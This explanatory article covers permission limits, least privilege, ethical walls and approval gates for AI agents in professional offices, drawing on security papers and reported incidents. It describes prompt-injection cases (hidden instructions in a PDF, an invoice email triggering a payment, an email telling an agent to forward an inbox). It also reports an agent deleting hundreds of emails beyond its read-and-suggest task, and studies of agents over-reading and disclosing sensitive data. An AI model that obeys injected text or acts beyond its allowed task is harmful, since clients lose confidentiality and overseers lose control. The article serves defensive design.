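# Permission limits and human approval for AI agents in professional offices

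## Office agents, their permissions and the people who approve their work

An AI agent is a system that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out using tools, which are programs that search a mailbox, open a file, send a message or change a record. Law firms, clinics and accountancy practices have begun to give agents work that staff used to do by hand. Much of that work involves confidential files and goes out under a professional's name. Whoever installs an agent therefore has to decide what it may read, what it may do, and which of its actions a person should review first.

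A permission is a technically enforced rule about what an agent may read or do. An approval gate is a point at which the agent must stop until a person, the approver, allows or refuses the next step. Computer security had versions of both long before language models existed. They are harder to apply to agents because a language model selects the actions, partly based on text that strangers wrote.

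### From chatbot to agent

When a lawyer pastes a contract into a chatbot and gets a summary back, nothing outside the chat window changes until the lawyer acts. An agent can make changes itself, without waiting for the lawyer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as AI models working with computer systems on a user's behalf by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise them and save the summary to a text file. From that one request, the agent can search the mailbox, retrieve several messages and write a file to the disk.

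In *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (National Law Review, 2026), the legal software company Filevine argued that lawyers who supervise an agent must control what it may do as well as check what it wrote. Filevine gives the example of a building foreman who must pour a foundation by Friday, learns that the concrete truck cannot come before Monday, and hires another crew at a fifty per cent premium without asking anyone. The instruction was sound, but nobody had limited what the foreman could do to carry it out. An agent that goes beyond its task in this way is overreaching. Filevine sells products in this market, but its argument does not depend on them.

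Professional offices use chatbots much more than agents. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, surveyed more than 1,500 people in law, tax and accounting, corporate risk and government for its *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026). Forty per cent said their organisation used generative AI, which writes text on request, up from 22% a year earlier. Only 15% said their organisation used agents, and another 53% said it was planning or considering them. These figures are only a rough guide, since some respondents confused the two technologies when explaining their views and the data date from early 2026. One American lawyer told Thomson Reuters that agentic AI "removes oversight a step too far" and preferred to prompt a system and review the result.

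General AI use has spread faster. The State Bar of Texas reported in *Texas Attorneys AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) that 62% of the state's attorneys use AI, up from 30% two years before. A later Thomson Reuters survey of 1,816 professionals, covered by Legal Tech Monitor in *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026), found that 34% use AI tools their organisation has not approved. Neither figure counts agents, but the second is relevant because a firm cannot set permissions on a tool it does not know about.

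### One request, step by step

At a fictional law firm with twelve lawyers, an associate working on a dispute that is close to settling asks the firm's agent to read the settlement file, draft a summary, email it to the client and record the associate's time. The file belongs to one matter, a law firm's word for one client's case or engagement. The file contains draft terms, correspondence, the firm's own notes of advice and a PDF from the opposing party. The agent is connected to the firm's document store, email and time-recording system.

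*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes how such a request is carried out. An ordinary program, the host, first gives the model the associate's words and a list of the available tools, with the inputs each one takes. The model then makes a plan, which changes nothing outside the model. The plan might be to list the documents, read them, write the summary, send it and log the time.

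Next the model produces a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its inputs, for example to open a particular document or send certain text to a certain address. To carry out the call, the host presents a credential, a digital key or token that the outside system accepts as proof of access. The outside system checks the credential, performs the operation and returns a result. The host adds that result to the model's input, and the model produces the next call. This repeats until the summary is in the client's inbox and a time entry is on the matter's ledger.

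Many of the problems begin with the credential. The crudest kind, a static key, works for anyone who holds it. Better systems use delegated tokens under a standard called OAuth, which lets a person authorize one program to act on their account in another. Each token has a scope that limits what it permits, but Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary scopes are coarse. One named "email.send" lets the holder send email without restricting the recipient, content or task. The associate had in mind one message to one client, but the token would also allow a message to the opposing party with the firm's advice attached.

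In their account, a request like "summarize and send the report" expresses a goal and leaves the model to infer the operations. A machine could check an explicit statement of the permitted operations, files, recipients and time window, but hardly anyone writes one before making such a request.

### Reading and acting

Some tool calls only read information, while others act by changing something. In the fictional request, the agent reads when it opens the documents and acts when it sends the email and records the time. Sending the email is the more serious action because the firm can correct a wrong time entry before the bill goes out, but it can't take back an email once the recipient has read it.

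Surapani and colleagues rate reads as less risky than actions but count both as calls that need authorisation. This makes sense in an office, where an agent that opens another client's file may already have breached a confidence. Separate permissions can also combine to allow a leak, as when one rule lets an agent open a sensitive file and another lets it send email.

Reading also affects what the agent does next, because everything it reads is added to the text the model uses to choose its next tool call. The opposing party's PDF is untrusted content, meaning it was written by someone with no authority to instruct the agent. If its author hid instructions in it, the agent may follow them as if the associate had typed them. This attack is called prompt injection.

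### Asking the agent and stopping the agent

If the associate adds "Ask me before you send anything" to the request, a good model will usually comply. But the instruction works only if the model follows it. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same point about training. A developer who trains a model never to do something gets only a statistical guarantee, which varies with the input and the context. If a model correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can search systematically for the other 1%.

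The firm could instead use a permission, issuing the agent a credential that lets it create email drafts but not send them. Whatever the PDF led the model to attempt, no message could leave through that connection. Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt cannot enforce a limit, and that enforcement needs a separate control that can examine a call and refuse or alter it before it takes effect. They still see value in better training because it reduces the number of bad calls that reach this control, but training cannot be the only barrier, and it leaves no record of who allowed what.

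Placing that control close to the model gives it the most information about the task, but a call that takes another route may bypass it. A control inside the email system is hard to avoid, but it can often check only the credential. Surapani and colleagues sensibly recommend several layers, though a twelve-lawyer firm will not want to do that much work itself.

An approval gate can be either an instruction or a permission, and the screen may look the same in both cases. It is an instruction if the model decides when to ask, and a permission if the host holds back every send call until someone clicks. The National Law Review article proposes a firm rule that no agent may email a client, opposing counsel or a court without a human "release click". If that rule is only written into a prompt, it is an instruction that the model might not follow. A firm buying an agent should find out which kind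 of gate it has.

### Three principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a paper about shared mainframes, is the source of the standard vocabulary for these controls. It lists eight design principles for controlling access to stored information, three of which matter most for office agents.

Least privilege means that every program and every user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, but it also leaves investigators fewer programs to examine after a misuse. For the associate's request, least privilege would mean access to one matter's file, one client's address and one timesheet, and only until the task is finished.

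Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "complete mediation" for checking every access. They were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because somebody may have changed the authority since. If a firm takes an associate off a matter at eleven, a host that checked only at nine will keep opening documents. Checking every access is more pressing with agents because nobody knows the sequence of calls when the task begins.

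The third principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse unless someone has given permission. This makes mistakes in the permissions easier to notice. If the fictional firm keeps a list of addresses the agent may write to and forgets to add the client's new one, the email fails, the associate complains, and somebody fixes the list that afternoon. If the firm instead keeps a list of forbidden addresses and leaves out the opposing party's new lawyers, the agent can email them without an error message, and the firm may learn of the mistake only from the other side.

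Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles more as warnings than as absolute rules, and agents make them hard to apply. The developer of a phone app knows in advance what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs. An agent's task isn't known until the user types it, and then it changes. Christodorescu and colleagues give an example from software work in which a user asks an agent to comment on one numbered issue in a project tracker. The agent needs only to open that page and write in one box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which requires different access, and by now the agent's working text may include material from outsiders. Clearing that text before setting new permissions is safe, but it discards what the agent has learned. Nobody has a general solution, and the same problem will arise in an office when an associate adds "and copy in the insurer" halfway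 through a task.

### The confused deputy

A program can stay within its permissions and still do harm on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, and to let it save them, the company had given it authority to write files in its own directory, which also held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file, the operating system let the compiler write there because it had the authority, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

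No part had malfunctioned. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters" because it held authority from both the customer and the company, and had no way to mark which one it was using. The code was correct when it was written, and became wrong later when somebody added the extra authority. Testing for particular file names would have been endless, since the directory held other sensitive files. Hardy preferred to use a token, called a capability, that both identifies a file and grants access to it. A customer would give the compiler a token for the output file, and could not give it a token they did not have.

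The same problem can arise with an agent without any odd file names. Surapani and colleagues trace a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. Hardy's compiler followed fixed code, whereas a model's choice depends on wording and can vary from one run to the next. At the fictional firm, the agent that reads the opposing party's PDF has a login, although the opposing party has none.

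### Who holds authority

Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties in a chain of five levels to track whose authority an action uses. The table applies these levels to the fictional firm.

| Level | At the firm | Part in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| User | The associate | Starts the task and sets its purpose |
| Operator | The firm | Chooses tools, issues credentials, sets policy |
| Agent | The model that plans the work | Proposes tool calls |
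| Sub-agent | A helper the agent starts, say to summarise long documents | Does one part of the task |
| Tool | Document store, email, time recording | Carries out the call and returns text |

Each level should have less authority than the one above it. A helper that summarises documents does not need to send email, so it should not inherit that permission from the agent that started it. The top two levels, the firm and the associate, also limit each other. The firm may forbid something the associate asks for, and an associate is not entitled to use a tool just because the firm has it. Tools are an awkward case because they carry out instructions and also give the agent text written by other people, as an email inbox does.

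Even a perfect signed log of this chain can prove only that the associate's credential authorised an email, not that the associate intended to send it, because the associate approved only a goal. An approval gate can help by showing the specific message, with its recipient and attachments, to a person who has authority over it. At a firm of twelve, that person will often be the associate who requested the work, who is busy, expects the summary to be fine, and may check less carefully as approval requests pile up. The lawyers remain answerable for the email either way.

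## Limiting what an agent can read

Writing the settlement summary requires one matter's file, but the associate's login at the fictional firm gives access to several hundred. An agent using that login can search all of them, and any passage it retrieves may end up in the email to the client. To limit what the agent can read, a firm first has to know how it finds documents.

### How an agent finds a document

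An agent usually starts from a search index, which a program builds in advance by reading every document in a store. Older indexes record which words appear where. A semantic index also turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have vectors close together. Microsoft's documentation for the index behind its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, gives the example of a search for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work. The search also covers words with related meanings, such as "elated" and "amazed".

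*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) describes how an email assistant retrieves information. The assistant turns the user's request into a vector, finds the mailbox items closest to it, and adds their text to the model's prompt. Closeness measures only relevance, so if the user requests a settlement summary, a search without a permission check may well rank the firm's advice to another client about a similar settlement near the top.

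A connector links the agent to a mailbox or document store that another company runs. Some connectors query the store live, while others copy documents into the AI vendor's own index and refresh the copy at intervals. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, a white paper comparing Copilot with its competitors, warns that such a copy can keep old permissions until the next refresh. Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted this kind of remembered permission check in 1975. A firm that often moves people on and off matters should therefore prefer live queries.

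### Where to check access

The least selective option is to keep a document out of the search index. Microsoft lets administrators exclude a whole site in SharePoint, its document store, and suggests this for sensitive data such as payroll. The exclusion also removes the site from ordinary organisation-wide search, so payroll clerks can't find its documents that way either.

A check at search time is more selective. The search program compares each result with the user's permissions and drops any that the user isn't allowed to open. Copilot's organisation-wide index works this way. But the program checks only the permissions of the person asking, and an agent often writes for somebody else, who might not have the same permissions.

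Bhatt and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, therefore want a permission check just before text enters the model's context, the text it works from. If Alice asks for a draft reply to Bob, the host may use only documents that both of them can open, unless Alice consents to including others. A law firm would need to adapt this rule because clients rarely have a login to the document store, and a literal check of the client's permissions would exclude the entire settlement file. The firm would need a separate record of what each client may see, or the associate would have to pick the documents.

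Checking the finished answer instead is too late. *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026) points out that the model has already read the text by then, and redacting the reply cannot undo that. In Liu's system for agent memory, direct lookup gives the same "not found" reply whether a record is missing or off limits, which is also worth copying. Law firms need this when the existence of a matter, such as a planned takeover, is secret.

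Ordinary code should make these checks against an access list. *ARBITER* (2025) used a language model as the filter and reached only 85% accuracy on synthetic roles and documents. Code applies a list the same way every time, though Bhatt and colleagues concede that the list can be wrong.

### Inherited access and over-shared files

Many office assistants can open whatever their users are allowed to open. Microsoft says Copilot shows only data that the user has permission to view. Some companies might not enforce even this limit. Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles (2026), in *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data*, imagine an intern who tells a new company agent that he or she sits on the board, and gets a list of acquisition targets. The three lawyers advise companies to match AI access to employees' existing access limits. This would stop the intern, provided the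 agent identified users by their login and ignored claims in the prompt about who they were.

However, existing limits are often looser than anyone realises. Suppose a partner at the fictional firm once saved a spreadsheet of proposed redundancies in a folder open to all staff. Nobody found it, because nobody had reason to look there. Then an associate asks the agent what changes are planned for the litigation team, and the semantic search finds the spreadsheet even though the question didn't mention redundancies. The associate always had permission to open the file, but before the agent, finding it took enough effort to keep it private.

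Microsoft warns SharePoint administrators that Copilot draws on everything a user can access, including broadly shared files the user doesn't know about. Its Microsoft 365 deployment guide calls over-sharing one of the most common risks of installing Copilot. Microsoft lists causes such as sharing settings that default to "everyone" and folders whose permissions differ from those of the surrounding site.

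Over-sharing seems to be widespread, although the best-known figures come from Varonis, a company that sells tools for fixing it. Its *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb for Your Data* (2025) announced findings from the IT systems of 1,000 organisations. More than 87% of the organisations had sensitive data exposed to every user, according to *Proactive Steps Needed to Mitigate AI’s Impact on Data Security*, a summary from CPABC, the accountants' body in British Columbia. The percentage doesn't show how much data each organisation had exposed.

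An agent limited to one matter avoids most of this, because its credential or search filter covers only that matter's file. It cannot read the redundancy spreadsheet, no matter who shared it. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing company AI, similarly argues that retrieval should depend on the purpose of a request as well as the user's identity. It also recommends logging each query with the documents used and the reason for allowing or refusing them.

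If the agent is confined to one matter, the associate can't ask it how the firm settled similar disputes, and it can't see documents misfiled under other matters. Being able to ask about past disputes may be one of the main reasons for buying an agent. Still, a firm that already files by matter will find it easier to confine the agent than to clean up ten years of careless sharing, and it can widen access for particular tasks later.

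### Ethical walls and the Brewer-Nash rule

An ethical wall keeps people who work for one client away from the files of another client whose interests conflict with the first's. The standard formal version comes from finance. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) models a market analyst who may advise any company as long as he has no inside knowledge of a competitor. It groups all the files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. The files a user may open depend on which files that user has opened before.

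Let X(o) be the conflict class of a file o, and Y(o) its company dataset. A user may open file r only if, for every file c that the user has already opened,

X(c) ≠ X(r) or Y(c) = Y(r).

In other words, each earlier file must belong to a different conflict class or to the same company. A further rule covers writing. A user may write to file b only if the reading rule allows access to b and the user has opened no file a for which

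Y(a) ≠ Y(b) and Y(a) ≠ Y₀.

Here Y₀ is a special dataset of sanitised information, from which someone has removed whatever would identify the company. Everyone may read it.

Suppose the firm acts, with both clients' consent, for two ferry companies, Alder and Birch, that are bidding for the same route. It also acts for a hotel, Cedar. Anna, a new lawyer, has not opened any of their files, so she may start with any of the three. If she opens Alder's file, she may still open Cedar's, because hotels and ferries are in different conflict classes. However, the system blocks her from opening Birch's file, because Birch is in the same class as Alder. If she had opened Birch's file first, the system would have blocked Alder's instead.

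The writing rule stops a leak that involves two people. Ben, a colleague, has opened Birch's and Cedar's files. If Anna copies Alder's bid price into Cedar's file, Ben can read it there, although neither of them has opened a forbidden file. The rule stops Anna from copying the price. Taken literally, it also stops her from writing anything in Alder's or Cedar's file, because she has read both, and no law firm could work like that. A practical version would apply the reading rule to Anna's whole history and the writing rule to each agent session separately. A session that has opened only Cedar's file could then write to it. Anna would still remember Alder's price, but the agent would not have read it in that session.

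Brewer and Nash insisted on a single reading history for each human user, covering every program that person uses. If each program had its own history, Anna could open Alder's file in one program and Birch's in another. An agent is another such program, so whatever it reads for Anna must count as read by Anna. If her agent has broad access and retrieves a passage from Birch's file during a general search on her first morning, she can no longer work for Alder, even if she never saw the passage. Confining the agent to one matter prevents this too.

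Some products do not enforce ethical walls at all. One is Channel Agent, an assistant for group channels in Microsoft's Teams chat program. Microsoft acknowledges in its compliance guidance that Channel Agent does not support information barriers, the company's term for such walls, and might return information that crosses them. Channel Agent also checks the permissions of the person asking, but not those of everyone else in the channel who will see the answer. Microsoft's own researchers had called for checking those other people's permissions in 2025. Administrators can turn Channel Agent off, and a firm with ethical walls should do so.

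### Memory that crosses matters

Many agents keep notes between sessions so they don't have to start over. On Monday, Anna's agent reads Alder's file and saves a note on how to price a ferry bid. On Tuesday, Ben's agent searches Birch's file, and the host adds the note to the model's context because it is relevant. Ben now has Alder's pricing, although every search was permitted. The breach happened on Monday, when Anna's agent wrote Alder's information to a store that people outside the matter could read.

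*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a similar example from a research group, in which an agent's shared "playbook" reveals one scientist's unpublished work to another. Experiments with synthetic users have produced such leaks. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test called MemLeak, in which a pooled memory returned one user's entries to another. Giving each user a separate store, filtering entries by owner, or checking who owns the returned text could each block the leak. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) notes that ordinary benchmarks clear the memory between tasks, so they may miss the problem.

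Separating memory by user isn't enough for a law firm, because Anna works for both Alder and Cedar. Liu proposes tagging each memory with the people present when the agent recorded it. If Aud(F) is the recorded audience of a memory F, and V is the set of people in the current conversation, the host may use F only if

V ⊆ Aud(F).

When Anna is working alone, the agent can read a note from an earlier meeting between her and Ben, but it can never read a note from Anna's own session when Ben is present. In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact reached the model's context. Liu acknowledges that this result follows from the rule's design and does not measure how well the rule would withstand real attacks.

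The rule also doesn't stop information from passing between clients when the same person works for both. When Anna works alone for Alder and then alone for Cedar, she is the only audience both times, so the agent can bring Alder's note into Cedar's session and then use it in a letter to Cedar. A firm should tag memories by matter as well as by audience. If its vendor can't do that, the firm should switch off memory between sessions.

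Training a model on client files causes the same problem and is harder to undo. Bhatt and colleagues would let people use such a model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training data, which could exclude nearly everyone at a firm with ethical walls.

### Confidentiality labels

A confidentiality label is a tag on a file or email that software can read and act on. In Microsoft's system, a label can encrypt a file and let some people view it without letting them copy its text. Copilot won't summarise a file for a user who lacks the copying right, though it may offer a link to it. But files do not inherit the label of the site that holds them, so labelling a matter's site "Confidential" does not label the documents in it. Copilot's chat also does not recognise labels on data from outside sources that comes in through plugins.

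Labels may also fail to restrict other companies' tools. In tests on 18 May 2026 for its white paper, Microsoft asked Copilot and three rivals to summarise the same SharePoint files. A policy blocked Copilot from a labelled, unencrypted file, but the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all read it through their connectors. The comparison was hardly fair, since Microsoft was testing its competitors against a policy written to block Copilot. Still, a firm that relies on such a policy may not be protected from the other AI tools its staff connect.

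A fault in early 2026 made Copilot ignore the labels as well. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes Microsoft's acknowledgement that emails with a confidential label "are being incorrectly processed by Microsoft 365 Copilot chat". The chat had been summarising messages from users' Sent and Drafts folders despite the labels and a policy that should have excluded them. Microsoft identified the fault on 21 January 2026 and had deployed a fix by 18 February.

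The damage seems to have been limited. A support dashboard for NHS staff in England attributed the problem to a "code issue". According to a report carried by GMX, the health service said that the emails stayed with their creators and that no patient information was exposed. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) mentions "privacy breaches", but neither Microsoft's notice nor the NHS account describes anyone reading another person's mail. The label check failed, but the check on each user's permissions apparently worked. Even so, a law firm that had promised a client to keep AI away from its correspondence, and had relied on the labels to do it, could have broken that promise.

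### Redaction and retention

Redaction removes the sensitive parts of a document so that the rest can be shared more widely. A firm might use it to fill the sanitised dataset in the Brewer-Nash model, for instance with old settlement agreements that any lawyer's agent may search. The firm has to delete the sensitive text before indexing the document, because a black box drawn over a line in a PDF often leaves the words underneath, where an agent can read them. Removing names may not be enough. Brewer and Nash assumed that sanitising works, but noted that it requires enough data to stop readers working out the source. A small firm with only one ferry client, for example, can't disguise a ferry settlement by deleting the client's name.

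Retention rules limit how much an agent can find. Microsoft recommends deleting content that no longer has business value, and a firm that must keep closed files for years can at least leave them out of the agent's index. The agent also creates records. According to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*, Copilot keeps prompts, responses and citations as an activity history that administrators can search and set retention periods for. A summary of a settlement may outlast the file it came from unless the firm applies the same deletion date to both.

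### The minimum necessary standard

US health privacy law comes close to requiring least privilege for reading. Under the Privacy Rule of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), clinics, hospitals and insurers must make reasonable efforts to use, disclose or request only the minimum health information necessary for the purpose. A clinic must identify which staff need which categories of information, and it may not use a patient's entire record without a specific justification. The standard does not apply when one provider sends records to another for treatment, or when the patient asks to see them.

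An agent that prepares insurance claims needs dates, codes and policy details. If it runs on a doctor's login, it can also read years of consultation notes, and the clinic would struggle to show that it had made a reasonable effort to limit the agent's access. Tests of how models behave suggest that telling the agent to open only what it needs is a weak substitute for a narrower login.

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,182 tasks in settings that included healthcare, finance and legal services. The records were synthetic, and nobody was attacking the agents. The agents could complete every task without going beyond a minimum set of data. In a task about fields in a record, for example, the agent could ask for two laboratory results or for everything about the patient. The researchers counted a failure whenever the agent received listed sensitive data that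 the task didn't need.

The failure rate ranged from 7% for a small Llama model, which completed only 54% of its tasks, to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4, which completed 86%. Models that finished more tasks generally took more unnecessary data. GPT-5.1 was an exception. It had almost the same completion rate as Claude Sonnet 4 but a failure rate of 21%, so a high completion rate doesn't require reading everything. Instructing models to hold back reduced the problem only slightly.

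Reading too much matters more if the agent passes on what it has read. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 simulated office tasks. Each task normally involved four pieces of information the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. The models disclosed at least one sensitive item in 16% to 51% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which did so least often, also left out nearly half of what the recipient needed.

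Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information cut its violation rate from 28% to 21%, but also cut the share of necessary information it conveyed from 93% to 81%. Violations rose as the researchers gave it more sensitive and necessary information. They nearly doubled when the user listed sources for it to consult without first checking them for sensitive content, as a hurried associate might.

Both studies used invented records and models from 2025 or earlier, and Fu and colleagues used a language model to simulate the office and judge the results. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a current agent would make these mistakes in a real firm. They still give a practical reason to start by limiting what an agent can read, because a model cannot disclose a document it never received.

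### The agent's reading list

For the settlement summary, the fictional firm could set these limits before the agent starts.

| Source | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Draft terms and correspondence on the settlement | Read | The summary is about these |
| The firm's notes of advice on the settlement | Read | The client is the only recipient |
| The opposing party's PDF | Read as untrusted content | It may contain hidden instructions |
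| The client's contact record | Name and email address | The agent needs nothing else to address the email |
| Time-recording system | The associate's entries on this matter | The agent can avoid a duplicate entry |
| The associate's mailbox | None | The relevant correspondence is already in the file |
| Other matters, including the same client's | None | The task doesn't need them |
| Saved memory | Notes from this matter only | Other notes could cross a wall |
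| Redacted precedents | None by default | A summary doesn't need them, though a draft agreement might |

The list depends on who will receive the email. If the associate adds the insurer halfway through, the notes of advice may have to come off it, because the insurer may have no right to see them. The model will already have read them, so the agent should write the summary again in a new session with the shorter list.

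## Limiting what an agent can do

The reading list keeps the settlement agent out of other clients' files. The agent also needs separate limits on its actions, because the reading list doesn't stop it from emailing the summary to the wrong person or deleting the draft terms.

### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to fill the model's context, so the agent compressed its earlier text to make room, a step called compaction. Yue said the compression lost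 her instruction. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer running it and shut down its processes.

The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says the agent "ignored her commands". If Yue, the director, is right, the agent could not have ignored the command because it no longer had it. She wasn't certain this was the full explanation, because she may have missed a "be proactive" line when she tried to remove them all from the agent's settings.

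Whatever the cause, the agent could delete email, although its task was only to read and suggest. A read-only credential would have prevented the deletions even after the instruction was lost. The agent later saved a rule to its memory about getting approval first, but that rule is another instruction with the same weakness. This was one person's inbox, but a clinic's or law firm's mailbox can easily be as large and would trigger the same compression.

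### Five levels of control

A firm can limit an agent's actions at five levels: inventory, invocation, argument, data and delegation.

An agent's inventory is the set of tools the model can see. An agent that only summarises email does not need tools that send, forward or delete it. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) describes hiding risky tools until a task needs them, so that the send tool appears only once the agent has a confirmed recipient. In simulated tests, this stopped hidden instructions from triggering the tools they targeted. The confirmation has to come from the user or a verified record, because the defence fails if text in an email can supply it. The host must also refuse calls to hidden tools, because a model can try to call a tool that isn't on its list.

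Invocation concerns whether the agent may use a visible tool at a given step. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design that the network company Cloudflare published in August 2026, gives an example from accounting. A nightly agent collects a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. At the start, the agent may also contact the processor's support desk. Once it has the report, the host removes that permission for the rest of the task. If a ledger entry then contains an instruction to attach the account history to a support case, the host blocks the request.

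Argument limits apply to the inputs of a call, such as the recipient of an email, the amount of a payment or the folder for a file. They matter most for the settlement summary, because the same send tool can reach the client or the opposing party. Buyers can't assume that a product has them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, and found that they shipped with control over which tools an agent has but no check on each call. Silverlock adds that the host must freeze the request before checking it and then carry out exactly that request; otherwise the recipient could change after the check.

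The data level limits how much information a tool returns. The contact tool should return only the two fields on the reading list, the client's name and email address. The time-recording tool can return "saved" rather than the matter's whole ledger.

An agent's permission limits can also apply to the sub-agents it starts. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system for coding agents in which the host sets the maximum permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any of the project's files. When the agent starts a sub-agent, it proposes the sub-agent's permissions, which must stay within that maximum. An office host could likewise set the maximum before the agent opens a client's file.

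### Whose login the agent uses

The simplest way to connect an agent is to let it act under the associate's login. This arrangement, called delegated access, gives the agent every permission the associate has, including permission to delete documents and write to opposing lawyers. The logs may also not show whether the associate or the agent took an action.

A firm can instead give the agent its own identity. Microsoft recommended in July 2026 that each agent have a dedicated account with a named owner, a written purpose and roles based on small tasks, such as creating a draft. If several agents share one password, the firm can't tell which one acted and can't shut one out without disrupting the others. Surapani and colleagues suggest recording each agent as registered, active, suspended or retired. The firm removes a retired agent's access but keeps its record, which investigators may need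 later. Surapani and colleagues also want a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, because an agent approved to read a calendar poses a different risk once it can send email.

Giving an agent a separate identity can let users get around their own access limits. If the firm's agent is allowed to open every matter, an associate barred from one by an ethical wall could ask the agent to fetch a file from it. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, with the agent in the place of the compiler. The host must therefore identify both the agent making the request and the person it is acting for.

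Short-lived credentials can record both facts. In Silverlock's design, the agent's permanent identity only proves which agent is running. For each task, a broker exchanges it for a temporary token that names the agent, the person and the task, and expires when the task ends. The token works only with a second key, which the host holds and the model never receives, so a thief who copied the token alone couldn't use it. For the settlement summary, such a token might last half an hour, whereas a permanent key left in a log file would still open client files months later.

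Neither kind of account solves the problem of agents that staff connect themselves. Surapani and colleagues call these shadow agents and expect strict registration rules to produce more of them. A firm should make its approved way of connecting agents easy enough that associates have no reason to avoid it.

### The intersection rule

An agent should be able to do only what the user, the agent and the task all permit. If U is the set of actions open to the associate, A the set the firm allows this agent to perform for anyone, and T the set this task requires, the effective permissions are

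U ∩ A ∩ T.

The symbol ∩ means that only actions found in all three sets remain. The table shows how this works at the fictional firm.

| Action | Associate | Agent | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email the summary to the client | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Email the opposing lawyers | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Delete an old draft because the associate asked | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
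| Read the file after the associate has left the matter | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |

The last row works only with complete mediation, so the host has to work out the intersection again at every call.

Silverlock takes a task's permissions from a template that someone approves once and the host reuses. A firm therefore needs about one template for each kind of task, however often it runs them. LawFuel's *Legal AI Agents Need Matter-Specific Authority Budgets* (2026), an opinion article, offers some sensible starting points. A discovery agent could read documents in one workspace, a docketing agent could prepare a court filing for a person to submit, and a billing agent could flag anomalies but not move money. These follow limits that firms already place on junior staff.

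The rule assumes that the agent works for one person at a time. If it answers questions in a team channel, the cautious choice is to limit it to the permissions that everyone there shares, which may leave it able to share very little. Silverlock does not think anyone can yet build a complete solution for shared agents. The fictional firm can avoid the problem by running a separate session for each lawyer.

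### Checking a call before it runs

A policy engine is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against written rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on its inputs. The engine checks the rules that forbid calls first, then those that allow them, and blocks any call that matches neither. After blocking a call, it can end the task, consult the user or return an error message so that the agent can try something else.

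Writing rules by hand for every request would often take longer than doing the work. Progent therefore has a language model draft the first policy from the user's words, before the agent has read any outside content. The policy may have to change later. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list requires a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes also allowing the tools that read email and post messages.

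Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy blocked. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, makes the comparison. Adding the new tools fails the test, so that change needs approval. Restricting Slack messages to one recipient passes. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule that allows sending email, so the engine blocks the call.

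Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks with hidden attacks. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as useful. The initial policy alone cut the share to 2.5%. The researchers had set the system to approve every expansion of the policy, to imitate a careless user, so the approval step did not contribute to the reduction. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, which suggests that a more careful approver wouldn't face many requests, at least on tasks like these.

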